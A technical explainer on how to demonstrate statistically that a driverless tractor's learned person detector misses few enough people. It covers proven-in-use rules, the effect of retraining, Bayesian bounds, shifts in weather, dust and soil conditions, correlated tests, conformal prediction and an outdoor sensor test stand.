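A system's failure rate can change even if its software does not. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, recall that one of its software faults took effect only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the fault became more likely to take effect as they gained experience. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had run for roughly 50,000 hours without a failure before the first incident. That record rules out only failure rates above 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so it would not have supported even SIL 1. On a farm, a detector's probability of a miss can change with the weather and the season.

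Experts disagree about how closely the test has to match later use. Ladkin and Littlewood require an identical distribution of inputs, and give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode. The software may have a perfect record because no user ever entered the combination that switches this mode on. A new user whose inputs differ only by that combination will see failures that never appeared in the record. Schäbe and Braband think it is enough if the assumptions hold approximately and the environments are similar. But they also cite the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed in 1996 because software reused from Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's greater horizontal acceleration.

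How closely the test conditions must match those in the field depends on the target miss probability. If a fraction f of future encounters happen in conditions that the test left out, then in the worst case the detector misses everyone in them, which adds f to its miss probability. For a target of 1 in 10, a few such encounters in a thousand hardly matter. For a target of 1 in 10,000, one such encounter in 10,000 can be enough to reach the limit. A tractor needs a low enough miss probability that even rare conditions left out of the test can matter.

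Misses are easy to notice in a staged test, where the crew knows the dummy's location, but much harder to notice in a working fleet. If a driverless tractor fails to detect a walker who then steps out of the way, there may be no stop, injury or report. If the manufacturer learns of only one miss in ten, 3 million hours without a reported miss rule out only miss rates above 10⁻⁵ per hour. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require perfect failure detection. For a fleet, that would mean having a person or a separate system check the recorded images for people.

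### What IEC 61508 accepts, and what retraining does to the count

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 gives guidance on estimating the reliability of existing software from its record of use. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) explain in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* that the annex is informative, meaning it gives advice and sets no requirements. A manufacturer might use it to argue that software built to the rules for SIL 1 qualifies for SIL 2 because it has run successfully for a long time. According to Schäbe and Braband, a claim of SIL 1 requires 300,000 operating hours without a dangerous failure, which matches the 3/T rule for a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

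The conditions resemble the assumptions above. *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, lists one prerequisite, that test data must have the same distribution as the demands during operation. A contributor reported that almost everyone agreed the annex is not enough, but that they disagreed a lot about what else it should contain. Ladkin and Littlewood complain that it contains much less than a basic statistics course. Assessors had told Ladkin that many developers simply want to enter their operating hours and read off a SIL.

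The most important requirement for a learned detector is that the software stay the same. Kaindl and Kramer read the annex as covering only software that has not changed at all. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) notes that a claim of "proven in use" requires an identical program file and a long record, for example a year or more, which can prevent developers from quickly improving a model by retraining it. Retraining can change every number in the network. Schäbe and Braband say that even a small repair to ordinary software usually makes it a different component for this purpose.

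A manufacturer that retrains its detector every winter therefore collects only 500,000 fleet hours on each version. Even if the detector misses nothing in that time, the test rules out only rates above 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is within level b. With four updates a year, each version gets 125,000 hours, and the limit rises to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is within level a. On either schedule, no version collects enough hours to support level d, however many years the fleet works.

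The manufacturer may be able to carry over some confidence from earlier versions of the detector, since the same team trained them in the same way. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate how much confidence a development method's past successes justify. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the expected probability of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five detectors that met the reliability target, the sixth therefore has a 6/7 probability of meeting it. This is encouraging, but it leaves a one-in-seven chance that the sixth misses the target, and it assumes that someone has established that the first five met it.

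A more practical remedy is to save the images from all 30,000 staged encounters and run each new version on them, without driving the tractor again. At 44 pairs of images per encounter and ten pairs a second, this takes about 37 hours on one of the tractor's own computers. The recordings must not be part of the training data, though, and the developers cannot keep using them to choose between versions. Otherwise they would gradually select a detector that does well on these particular encounters, and the result would no longer be a good measure of how it performs on new ones.

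### Why very low rates are out of reach

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, wrote about aircraft. If a flight-control program may fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure must be at least about 10¹⁰ hours. At that rate, even 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure. They call rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability" and rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ moderate reliability. Level d falls in the moderate range and level e in the ultrareliable range. Their argument therefore rules out a statistical demonstration of level e in most circumstances, but level d could be demonstrated with enough money and time.

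Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to shorten the test. One is to repair the program after each failure and extrapolate from the improvement, using a reliability growth model. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six faults. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend to the level an aircraft needs and found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

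Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130, the ratio was 70. Frequent faults show up early, so later repairs remove rarer ones and improve the program less. Developers who retrain a detector on its misses should expect something similar, since they will collect common mistakes long before rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a bad repair can do unlimited damage, so developers cannot assume that each retraining helps.

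The other shortcut is to combine several programs, but this reduces testing only if their failures are independent. If two detectors each miss 1 person in 100 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person only once in 10,000 encounters. A crew could then test each detector with about 300 encounters and multiply the results. However, programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute such failures to some inputs being harder for everyone. A child half hidden in maize, for example, is hard for any camera-based detector to see. Unless the crew can assume independence, it has to measure how often both detectors miss the same person, which again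 takes 30,000 encounters for a target of 1 in 10,000.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected the idea that their earlier work had set a fixed numerical limit. How much reliability an engineer can show depends on the system and the evidence available. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but doubts about the test equipment, and about the program that decides whether an answer is correct, then mattered more. Similar doubts apply to tests that use rendered fields and people. A computer could generate 30,000 encounters in a few days, but they are evidence of a detector's reliability only if it would treat real encounters in the same way.

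The UK's nuclear industry set a limit by convention. Under draft guidance from 1991, which Littlewood and Strigini cite in their earlier article, assessors were never to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. The example tractor's detector would have to meet that same figure.

### Starting from what assessors already believe

The bounds so far use only the test result. Bayesian statistics can also include what else the manufacturer knows about the detector. Before the test, an assessor describes their belief about the miss rate, which is called the prior. They then use Bayes' rule to update this belief with the test result.

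Littlewood and Strigini first considered an assessor who starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After T hours without a failure, this assessor puts the chance of another T hours without one at 50%. Suppose 100 tractors have worked one season, 50,000 hours in total, without a miss, and the manufacturer then expands the fleet to 1,000. The larger fleet will work 500,000 hours in its first season, and the assessor would put the chance of no misses in that time at 50,000/(50,000 + 500,000), or about 9%.

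A stronger prior helps, but then most of the final confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor must believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor has to start out 46% confident that the system will survive that long, and the test raises this to 50%.

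Conservative Bayesian inference addresses the objection that assessors can choose a convenient prior. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything they leave open. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) start from the observation that assessors can rarely collect enough evidence to remove all doubt about a claim.

For the example tractor, suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the detector misses no more than 1 person in 100,000, and makes no other claim about its miss rate. The target is 1 in 10,000. The worst prior consistent with this belief puts 90% of the probability on a miss rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, because a detector that only just fails the target is the hardest to expose by testing. Before the test, the odds that the detector meets the target are therefore 9 to 1. Each encounter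 without a miss multiplies these odds by (1 − 10⁻⁵)/(1 − 10⁻⁴), or about 1.00009. To be 95% sure, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes ln(19/9) / 0.00009, or about 8,300 encounters without a miss.

That is little more than a quarter of the 30,000 encounters in the classical calculation. The result is also more useful, because the 95% is now the probability that the detector meets the target. But the reduction depends on the assessor being 90% sure. An assessor who is only 50% sure needs about 32,700 encounters, and one who is 10% sure needs about 57,000.

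Good development practice might justify a prior as strong as 90%. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that such practice is evidence that a program may contain no faults at all. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail because of a particular kind of flaw, and checking their answers against systems already in use. Freedom from faults is plausible for a short, simple program, but nobody expects a learned detector never to miss anyone. Its assessor therefore has to defend a particular miss rate, and the best evidence for that is more testing.

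### Dividing the conditions into cells

A manufacturer can learn more from its test by dividing the possible inputs into cells. It estimates the miss probability in each cell, multiplies it by the share of encounters that the operational profile assigns to that cell, and adds the results to get the overall miss probability.

Even with only two cells, the method shows how well a test result applies to another farm. Suppose the crew staged 27,000 encounters on bare soil and 3,000 in maize, all without a miss. On a farm with the same mix, this rules out miss probabilities above 1 in 10,000. On a farm where half of all encounters happen in maize, it rules out only those above 1 in 2,000, because the detector's misses might all occur in maize, where it was tested on only 3,000 encounters. Sorting encounters into cells therefore helps the manufacturer see where the second farm needs more testing,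 though it does not reduce the number of encounters needed for the first.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the idea with much smaller cells. In their simplest example, a network sorts points on a square into two classes. They divide the square into 62,500 cells, each slightly smaller than the shortest distance between two points of different classes, so that one answer should be correct throughout a cell. They estimate the share of inputs that fall in each cell by smoothing the pattern of the collected points. They then test the network on random points in each cell and add up the error rates, weighted by those shares.

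The estimated error probability was 0.49%. With equal weights it would have been 0.30%, because the network made most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, where many points lay. On ordinary test data, however, the network was wrong 1.8% of the time. Dong and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the network is robust. But if the test points followed the same profile, their error rate was already a fair estimate of the error probability, and it was more than three times as high. One possible reason for the gap is that, in cells that contain no data, the method treats the network's own majority answer as correct, so a network that is consistently wrong in such a cell is counted as right.

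Photographs have far too many possible cells to test them all. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into a few numbers (eight, for a simulated underwater vehicle), estimate the profile from these, and test small changes to the pixels of a sample of images. They also tried the method on a real ground robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. There, training meant to make the network resist small changes to the image lowered its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and could make it less reliable overall.

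The method is hard to apply on a farm because its weights require a representative record of encounters, and the 1,000 example tractors would meet only about 5,000 people a year. A situation that makes up 1 encounter in 10,000 would probably not appear in a year's record. The cells without data also matter most, and in those cells the network's majority answer could label a half-hidden child as maize. Small changes to the pixels of known images do not produce a new posture or a different crop. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that learning the profile from sparse data and finding the correct answers remain difficult. They expect both to be easier for cars, which have millions of miles of recorded driving.

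The method also measures only whether the network classifies an image correctly. Dong and colleagues leave object location, detection timing and tracking to later work. Their calculation would therefore count a correct classification as a success even if it came too late for the tractor to stop.

Kaindl and Kramer would instead use a generalisation bound from learning theory. This is an upper limit on a network's true error rate, calculated from its training results and a measure of its complexity. Developers would add training data until the bound was low enough, then use the bound in the risk analysis. They acknowledge that adding hand-picked difficult cases can break the assumption that training and test data have the same distribution. The bounds available in 2020 also differed from the measured error by orders of magnitude, which made them more useful for ranking networks than for showing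 that a network misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000.

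## How weather, season and soil break the assumptions of reliability testing

A test of 30,000 staged encounters without a miss supports a claim of 1 miss in 10,000 only if later encounters come from the same mix of conditions. Farm conditions can change within an hour, for example when drying soil starts to blow behind the cultivator or the sun sinks into the cameras' view.

### What changes in front of the sensors

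A low sun saturates part of the camera image and turns a person standing in front of the sun into a dark outline. Cameras that measure depth by projecting a pattern onto the scene are accurate from 0.5 to 5 m, but can lose accuracy in intense sunlight or when crop leaves reflect strongly (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Environmental Perception for Unmanned Ground Agricultural Machinery*). The farm-vehicle project in *Ambient awareness for agricultural robotic vehicles* (2021) added a thermal camera, which needs no light source, to overcome problems with shade and direct sun.

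Fog reduces an object's contrast more the farther away it is. *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenes, uses a standard model in which the share of an object's light that reaches the camera is e^(−βd), where d is the distance and β depends on the density of the fog. Visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. In the densest simulated fog, with 50 m visibility, a person 30 m away keeps 17% of their contrast. At 7.8 m, the distance by which the example tractor must detect them on dry ground, they keep 63%. A slow tractor can therefore work in fog that would be too thick for a fast car, if its detector works at the lower contrast. Fog affects a lidar more than a camera, because a lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and each pulse crosses the fog twice.

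Rain leaves drops on the lens, and wheels throw up spray from the wet ground. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) reports that camera and lidar detection programs miss objects in road spray and report objects that are not there. The spray behind a truck at 60 km/h can weaken lidar signals by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of their power. A tractor at 18 km/h throws up far less water, but a crop sprayer produces its own mist.

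Field machines also make their own dust. *Autoware in Construction* (Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues, 2026) describes work on driverless dump trucks, where dust came from wind, tyres, falling material and engine exhaust. A lidar pulse can return several echoes. Dense dust nearby dominated the measurements when the lidar reported the strongest echo, but more of the ground and the objects behind the dust remained visible when it reported the last one. The team then discarded faint echoes from above the ground as dust. A mannequin behind the dust still returned strong echoes, but ground seen through the dust returned echoes as faint as those from the dust itself. A filter of this kind might therefore also delete a person in dark clothes.

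Clothing also affects whether a lidar can detect a person through dust. *When the Dust Settles* (Phillips, Guenther and McAree, 2017) found that dust began to affect a commercial lidar when the air let through less than 71 to 74% of the light, though this varied a good deal with conditions. The lidar could still measure the distance to a retroreflective target when only 2% of the light got through, but a dull target needed 6%. It may therefore still measure the distance to a worker wearing reflective strips in dust that hides a child in a plain coat. Software can remove some of the dust from camera images. *RB-Dust* (2023) used footage filmed from a tractor cab while a disc harrow raised dust, and the method it tested removed thin dust very well but reached its limits in dense dust.

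Mud on a lens stays until someone cleans it, so it can affect every encounter in the meantime.

The crop changes more slowly but more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues describe bare fields with some debris at tillage, increasingly dense crops during spraying and fertilising, and mature or flattened crops with residue at harvest. A person who is fully visible in April may be hidden except for a hat in July. Felske and colleagues point out that cultivating, mowing and chopping also continuously change the field, so the background can differ between the tractor's first and last passes.

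Wet soil is darker than dry soil. According to *Modeling soil moisture-reflectance*, a study based on aerial images, moisture can affect soil reflectance more than soil type does. Tests that cover many soil types, but only in dry weather, may therefore miss the larger effect.

### Changes in inputs, in encounters and in meaning

These changes affect a reliability test in different ways, depending on what stays the same.

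Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a change in the time of day as an example. On a farm, overnight rain darkens the soil, but the tractor must still stop for a worker kneeling on it. The detector may miss more workers because few of its training images showed dark soil.

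How often a robot encounters people can also change with the season. A vegetable field might have one encounter per 100 hours in April and one per hour at picking time. If a detector misses 1 person in 10,000, its rate of missed detections then rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per hour, from the upper limit of level d to that of level a. The miss rate per encounter is still valid, so only the hourly rate has to be recalculated.

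An ambiguous image is also more likely to show a person when more people are in the field. Suppose a bright patch among the leaves is 20 times as likely when a person is there as when nobody is. If people are present in 1 of 1,000 views, about 2% of the views with a bright patch contain a person. That share rises to 69% when pickers are present in 1 of 10 views. A threshold that developers chose in April to avoid needless stops is therefore too high for the picking season.

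Finally, the right answer for the same input can change, which statisticians call concept shift. *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (2026) defines an obstacle for a farm rover as anything that deviates from what is normal in the field, so developers don't have to list every object in advance. But what is normal depends on the season. A heap of straw is normal on stubble in August but not on a seedbed in April. Soil can also cause a concept shift for a tractor that has to stop for people.

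### Wet soil and the distance needed to stop

If the tyres use all the available friction, the braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². *Experimental Research on Kinematic Features of Agricultural Tractor Movement on Asphalt Pavement* (Waluś and Warguła, 2022) lists in a table a peak coefficient of 0.5 to 0.6 for a dry hard dirt road and 0.3 to 0.4 for a wet one. At 5 m/s, the braking distance is 2.1 m on the dry road with a coefficient of 0.6, and 4.2 m on the wet road with a coefficient of 0.3.

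With the half second of reaction time and the 0.3 m clearance, the detector must report a person at least 4.9 m away on the dry surface and about 7 m away on the wet one. If it first reports a kneeling worker at 6 m, the tractor stops in time on dry ground but hits the worker on wet ground, so identical images can count as a detection in the first case and a miss in the second.

These are the shortest distances the tyres allow, and the example tractor brakes more gently. Locked wheels lengthen the stop, since the sliding coefficient on the same road is only 0.2 to 0.3. The table does not cover loose or ploughed soil, and Waluś and Warguła ran their own braking tests on dry asphalt with an unloaded tractor. A cultivator in the ground would add drag and shorten the stop, while a heavy trailer could lengthen it.

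Rain can make a person harder to recognise, and it also requires the detector to recognise them sooner. The tractor could compensate by slowing to about 3.9 m/s, at which it needs the same 4.9 m to stop on the wet surface as it does at 5 m/s on the dry one.

### The same detector in clear air and in dust

The overall miss rate follows from the operational profile:

overall miss rate = sum of (share of encounters in a condition × miss rate in that condition)

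Suppose the example detector misses 5 in 100,000 people in clear air (5 × 10⁻⁵) and 5 in 1,000 in dust (5 × 10⁻³). If 1% of test encounters are dusty, the overall miss rate is 0.99 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 5 × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁴, and a very long test would show that the detector just meets the target of 1 in 10,000. If 20% of encounters are dusty at harvest, the miss rate rises to 0.8 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.2 × 5 × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻³. The same detector then misses people about ten times as often as the target allows.

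| Dusty encounters | Overall miss rate | Share of misses that occur in dust |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 20,000 | none |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 5% | 1 in 3,400 | 84% |
| 20% | 1 in 960 | 96% |
| 50% | 1 in 400 | 99% |

Each additional percentage point of dusty encounters uses up about half of the target. Two farmers with the same tractor can therefore have very different miss rates, and so can one farmer in different months. This is why Dong and colleagues call software reliability a "user-centred" property. A manufacturer that publishes a single miss rate also has to publish the mix of conditions it applies to.

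The formula is only as accurate as its miss rates, and "dust" can mean anything from a thin haze to a cloud that hides the headland. Published farm research often lacks these rates. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Intelligent Sensing and Adaptive Control for Low-Loss Soybean Harvesting* that soybean-harvest studies do not consistently measure how accuracy changes with dust, light or hidden crop parts, which they call a validation gap. Those studies mostly concern the crop rather than people, but a harvester's person detector works in the same dust.

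### Conditions that nobody tested

Some conditions will be missing from the test. If they make up a share u of future encounters, the detector could, in the worst case, miss every person in those encounters. The upper bound on the overall miss rate therefore cannot fall below u, however many encounters the crew stages in the tested conditions.

If u is 1 in 1,000, 30,000 encounters without a miss give a bound of about 1.1 in 1,000. Extending the test to 3 million encounters lowers the bound only to about 1 in 1,000. A crew could make better use of its time by testing in one new condition.

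To support a target of 1 in 10,000, the manufacturer has to show that u is below 1 in 10,000. By the same arithmetic as for misses, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 encounters from real work, all of a tested kind. Staged encounters do not count, because the crew chooses their conditions. The example fleet would need six years to collect that many encounters, and the weather and the crops grown might change in that time.

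The worst case can be too pessimistic. A detector that works in clear air and in thick fog is unlikely to miss everyone in thin fog, even if nobody tested it there. An assessor who can justify a miss rate of at most 1 in 10 for the untested conditions can lower the floor from u to u/10. That justification has to come from physics or from similar tests, because the encounter count is not evidence for it.

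### Why 10,000 encounters can count as 385

Suppose the crew stages 10,000 encounters in 20 days at one farm, 500 a day. Encounters on the same day share the weather, the soil, the crop and any mud on the lens, so their results tend to agree. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if two encounters on the same day are no more alike than two on different days, and 1 if all encounters on a day have the same result. With m encounters a day, the number of independent encounters that would carry the same information is roughly

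total encounters / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Assuming ρ is 0.05, the effective sample size is 10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.05), or about 385. With no misses, 10,000 independent encounters would rule out miss rates above 1 in 3,300, but 385 would rule out only rates above about 1 in 130.

Even a small correlation between misses on the same day can let an unsafe detector pass a test. For example, a detector might miss nobody on 49 days out of 50, but miss 1 person in 20 on the remaining day, when a low sun shines through a dirty lens. Two encounters on the same day then have a correlation of about 0.05, and the detector misses 1 person in 1,000 overall, ten times the target rate. A 20-day test has a 67% chance of including no such day, and the detector would then pass without a miss. If misses were independent, a detector with the same overall miss rate would get through 10,000 encounters without a miss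 in only about 1 test in 22,000.

Working faster doesn't help much. If the crew doubles its pace to 1,000 encounters a day, 20 days of testing are equivalent to 393 independent encounters instead of 385, and no pace can raise that above 400. If the crew spreads the original 10,000 encounters over 200 days, they are equivalent to about 2,900.

Days in the same season can also resemble each other. *Low Cost, High Efficiency* (2026) trained models to recognise places in a vineyard from lidar scans. Models trained on scans from February and March worked better in September than in June, although September was later. Crop stage mattered more than elapsed time, so 20 consecutive days in March may amount to one sample of a vineyard with little foliage.

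The same applies to farms. If two encounters at the same farm have a correlation of only 0.01, 10,000 encounters there give about as much information as 99 independent ones. Spread evenly over 100 farms, they give about as much as 5,000. Counting images would make the 20 days look like 440,000 results, even though they all come from one farm in one season. A test report should therefore state the number of farms and seasons before the number of encounters or images.

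*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests with correlated results and gives an upper bound on the failure probability that accounts for the correlation. However, a companion method in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) still requires each test case to be as likely in testing as in real operation. These methods can account for the correlation among 500 similar encounters in one day, but they do not make tests run in March representative of an August harvest.

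### Testing each condition separately

The most direct fix is stratified testing, which tests each condition separately. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) estimates the failure probability in a condition as 1/(2 + t) after t tests without a failure, then weights each estimate by that condition's share of use. The formula is the rule of succession, which Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods.

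Suppose the crew has staged 29,700 clear and 300 dusty encounters without a miss. With 1% dust in use, the combined estimate is 0.7 misses per 10,000 encounters. With 20% dust, it rises to 6.9, mostly because of the dusty estimate, which rests on only 300 encounters. If the crew had instead split the 30,000 encounters evenly between the two conditions, the estimate would be 0.7 for any mix of them. By this measure, an even split makes the estimate no higher under the original mix and protects it if the mix changes.

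When the mix of conditions changes, the method recalculates the risk. The manufacturer can then add tests until the risk returns to its old level, or keep running a fixed number of tests that lower it gradually. The method assumes that testers can list the conditions and know or notice their shares, and that harvest dust affects the detector the same way as test dust. It gives no estimate of the risk from a condition missing from the list.

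### Reweighting the results of an old test

A manufacturer that has already finished its test can reuse the results through importance weighting, which multiplies each result by the condition's share in use divided by its share in the test. In the dust example, each dusty encounter gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20 and each clear one a weight of 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. Averaged over many tests, the weighted miss rate equals the miss rate at harvest.

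But the estimate can be very unstable. One miss among the 300 dusty encounters adds 20/30,000 to the estimated miss rate, which is nearly seven times the target of 1 in 10,000. If there are no misses, every weight is multiplied by zero, so the estimated rate is zero for any mix. Importance weighting alone is therefore of little use for the test that manufacturers most want to pass.

Reweighting fails where the test has no data. If nobody tested in fog, the weight for fog is its share in use divided by zero, and there is no test result to multiply it by. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the condition formally. Inputs with zero probability in the old data must also have zero probability in the new data, so conditions can become more or less common, but no new ones can appear. The weights must also be right. If the true share of dust is 30% and the manufacturer assumed 20%, its estimate will be about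 a third too low.

### Bounds when the mix changes

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, solve the problem of a test without misses. They wrote for nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor in response to several classes of event. Their bound on the overall failure probability is

largest value of (share of a class in use / number of tests in that class) × ln(1/α)

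where 1 − α is the confidence, so ln(1/α) is about 3 at 95%. As in the earlier example of bare soil and maize, the worst case is that all the failures fall in the class with the fewest tests for its share of use.

For the 30,000 encounters with 300 in dust, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1 in 10,000 under the original mix. With 20% dust, it is 0.2 × 3/300, or 20 in 10,000. The bound rises twentyfold, while the miss rate in the earlier example rose only tenfold, because the manufacturer cannot rule out that all the misses occur in dust. Bishop and Povyakalo describe such an increase as a loss of relevant tests, which here leaves the equivalent of only 1,500 of the 30,000 encounters.

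In their own example, a class with 6 of 3,000 tests rises from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, and the exact bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 40 in 1,000. Adding 300 tests in that class, a tenth of the original total, lowers the bound to 2.2 in 1,000. A few tests in a rare condition can therefore lower the bound more than thousands in a common one. In the tractor example, about 6,000 dusty encounters would restore the bound of 1 in 10,000 for a harvest with 20% dust. Staging the missing 5,700 would take about 475 hours at one every five minutes. The crew can raise dust with a harrow, but can run fog tests only when fog occurs naturally.

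Splitting the original 30,000 encounters evenly gives a worse result under this bound than under the stratified estimate. The bound is as high as 2 in 10,000, depending on the mix, which is twice the target but far below 20 in 10,000.

If a class has no tests, the simple formula divides by zero. The general version of the method assigns each class as many failures as the evidence allows, starting with the worst-tested. An untested class could fail every time, so its whole share of use is added to the bound, which again cannot fall below u.

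The method's only assumption about how the detector performs in dust is that its miss probability there is the same in the test and in use. The method also requires independent tests and a limit on how common each class can become. These conditions suit a reactor better than a field, because reactor engineers have a list of the events that should cause a shutdown, and the protection system normally resets after each one. In a field, mud stays on the lens from one encounter to the next, and nobody has a complete list of the ways dust, light, crop and clothing can combine in front of a tractor.

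### Conformal prediction under shift

Conformal prediction uses calibration examples to set a threshold that limits how often the detector will be wrong. Suppose a crew records the detector's confidence in 999 encounters with people, and the manufacturer uses the tenth-lowest score as the threshold. If a new encounter comes from the same mix, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so the chance that it is below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000. The detector will then miss no more than 1% of people on average over such calibrations, however badly the network was trained. A badly trained network needs a lower threshold, which causes more needless stops.

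Calibration, like testing, requires a large number of encounters. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the manufacturer needs at least 9,999 calibration encounters and has to use the lowest score among them.

The guarantee also depends on the mix of conditions being the same in calibration as in use. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this with two groups, one harder than the other. If the easy group is more common in calibration than in use, the threshold is set on cases easier than those met in use. Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of people in clear air and 50% in dust. If 1% of calibration encounters were dusty, it misses about 1% of people in calibration and meets the 1% limit. At harvest, when 20% of encounters are dusty, it misses about 10%.

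*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee by weighting the calibration scores as importance weighting does. Low scores from dusty encounters then count for more, which lowers the threshold. The new encounter is also weighted, which can make the method unusable when there are few relevant calibration data. With 999 calibration encounters, about 10 of them dusty, the weights add up to about 999, and a new dusty encounter adds another 20. That is about 2% of the total weight, more than the permitted 1% of misses, so the method cannot set a useful threshold and has to treat every dusty view as a possible person. The tractor would stop until the dust settled, which is safe but would delay the harvest.

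To avoid this at a limit of 1%, the crew needs about 2,000 calibration encounters, with the same 1% of them in dust. At a limit of 1 in 10,000, it needs about 200,000, including 2,000 in dust. It would need fewer in total if it staged a larger share of them in dust.

Like importance weighting, the method assumes that every new condition also occurs in the calibration data and that the right answer for a given input stays the same. According to *KMM-CP*, the guarantee is exact when the weights are known. On a farm, the manufacturer would have to estimate the weights from records of weather and work, and errors in them weaken the guarantee.

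None of these repairs accounts for the longer stopping distance on wet soil, which can turn a timely detection at 6 m into a miss. To include this effect, testers have to treat the soil as part of the input and record, for every encounter, the stopping distance on that ground and the distance at which the detector reported the person. They can then recalculate the misses for another friction value without staging the encounters again. The tractor would still need an estimate of the ground's friction before it had to brake, or it would have to drive slowly enough to stop in time on the most slippery ground it might meet.

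## Outdoor trials of person-detecting sensors

The miss rates for clear air and dust in the examples so far were assumptions. To measure real ones, testers must put a dummy in front of a sensor many times, in real weather, and know the dummy's exact position each time. In the Agro-Safety project, a team at Osnabrück University of Applied Sciences in Germany built a test stand that does this day and night.

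### A moving dummy on a farm

Strautmann makes a driverless feed mixer that carries feed from a silo to the animals. The company needed sensors that reliably detect people outdoors but could not find any on the market. In response, Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues built the test stand described in *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method* (2021). It stood on a farm between a silo and a cultivated field, and had two motor-driven frames on a concrete base. One frame moved the sensors at 2 m/s, the mixer's top speed. The other moved a dummy at 2.3 m/s, which is about the pace of a jogging adult but slower than the 3.5 m/s a five-year-old can run.

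Eight manufacturers supplied 15 detection systems, each consisting of a sensor and the software that decides whether an object is present. The sensors were six ultrasonic sensors, three radars, three single-plane lidars, one multi-plane lidar, one stereo camera and one time-of-flight camera, which measures distance by timing the return of its own light. Each manufacturer adjusted its own systems, so the testers' settings could not explain a poor result. The team split the systems into three groups and tested one group at a time, because sensors of the same kind can interfere with each other.

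The dummy represents a child of six or seven and is normally used to test emergency brakes in cars. Its usual clothing reflects 40 to 60% of near-infrared light, which makes it easy for a lidar to detect. A standard for driverless industrial trucks requires only 2 to 6%. The team dressed the dummy in black cotton that reflects less than 2%, making it harder to detect than either standard requires.

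In some scenarios the sensors stay still while the dummy stands in front of them or zigzags through the area they cover. In others, both the sensors and the dummy move. The team did not test moving sensors with a stationary dummy, partly because longer runs would give the weather time to change between scenarios. This leaves out the case of a worker kneeling in the tractor's path, which the team says later tests on the vehicle itself have to cover.

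In *REDA*, Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022) report at least eight runs of three scenarios on each of 250 days, or more than 6,000 measurements for each system. A run starts every three hours and whenever the weather station reports conditions such as rain or fog.

### Comparing the measured area with the set area

Each manufacturer sets its system to watch a certain area in front of the sensor, and the system signals "yes" or "no" for whether something is in it. Every six milliseconds, the stand records this signal and the dummy's position relative to the sensor. Meltebrink and colleagues call the area covered by the "yes" positions the real environment detection area (REDA). To map this area, a program outlines the "yes" positions and subtracts any parts where the system did not report the dummy.

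Ideally, the measured area matches the set area. A "no" inside the set area means the system missed the dummy or was slow to report it. A "yes" outside it is a false or premature detection, which could make a working machine stop needlessly.

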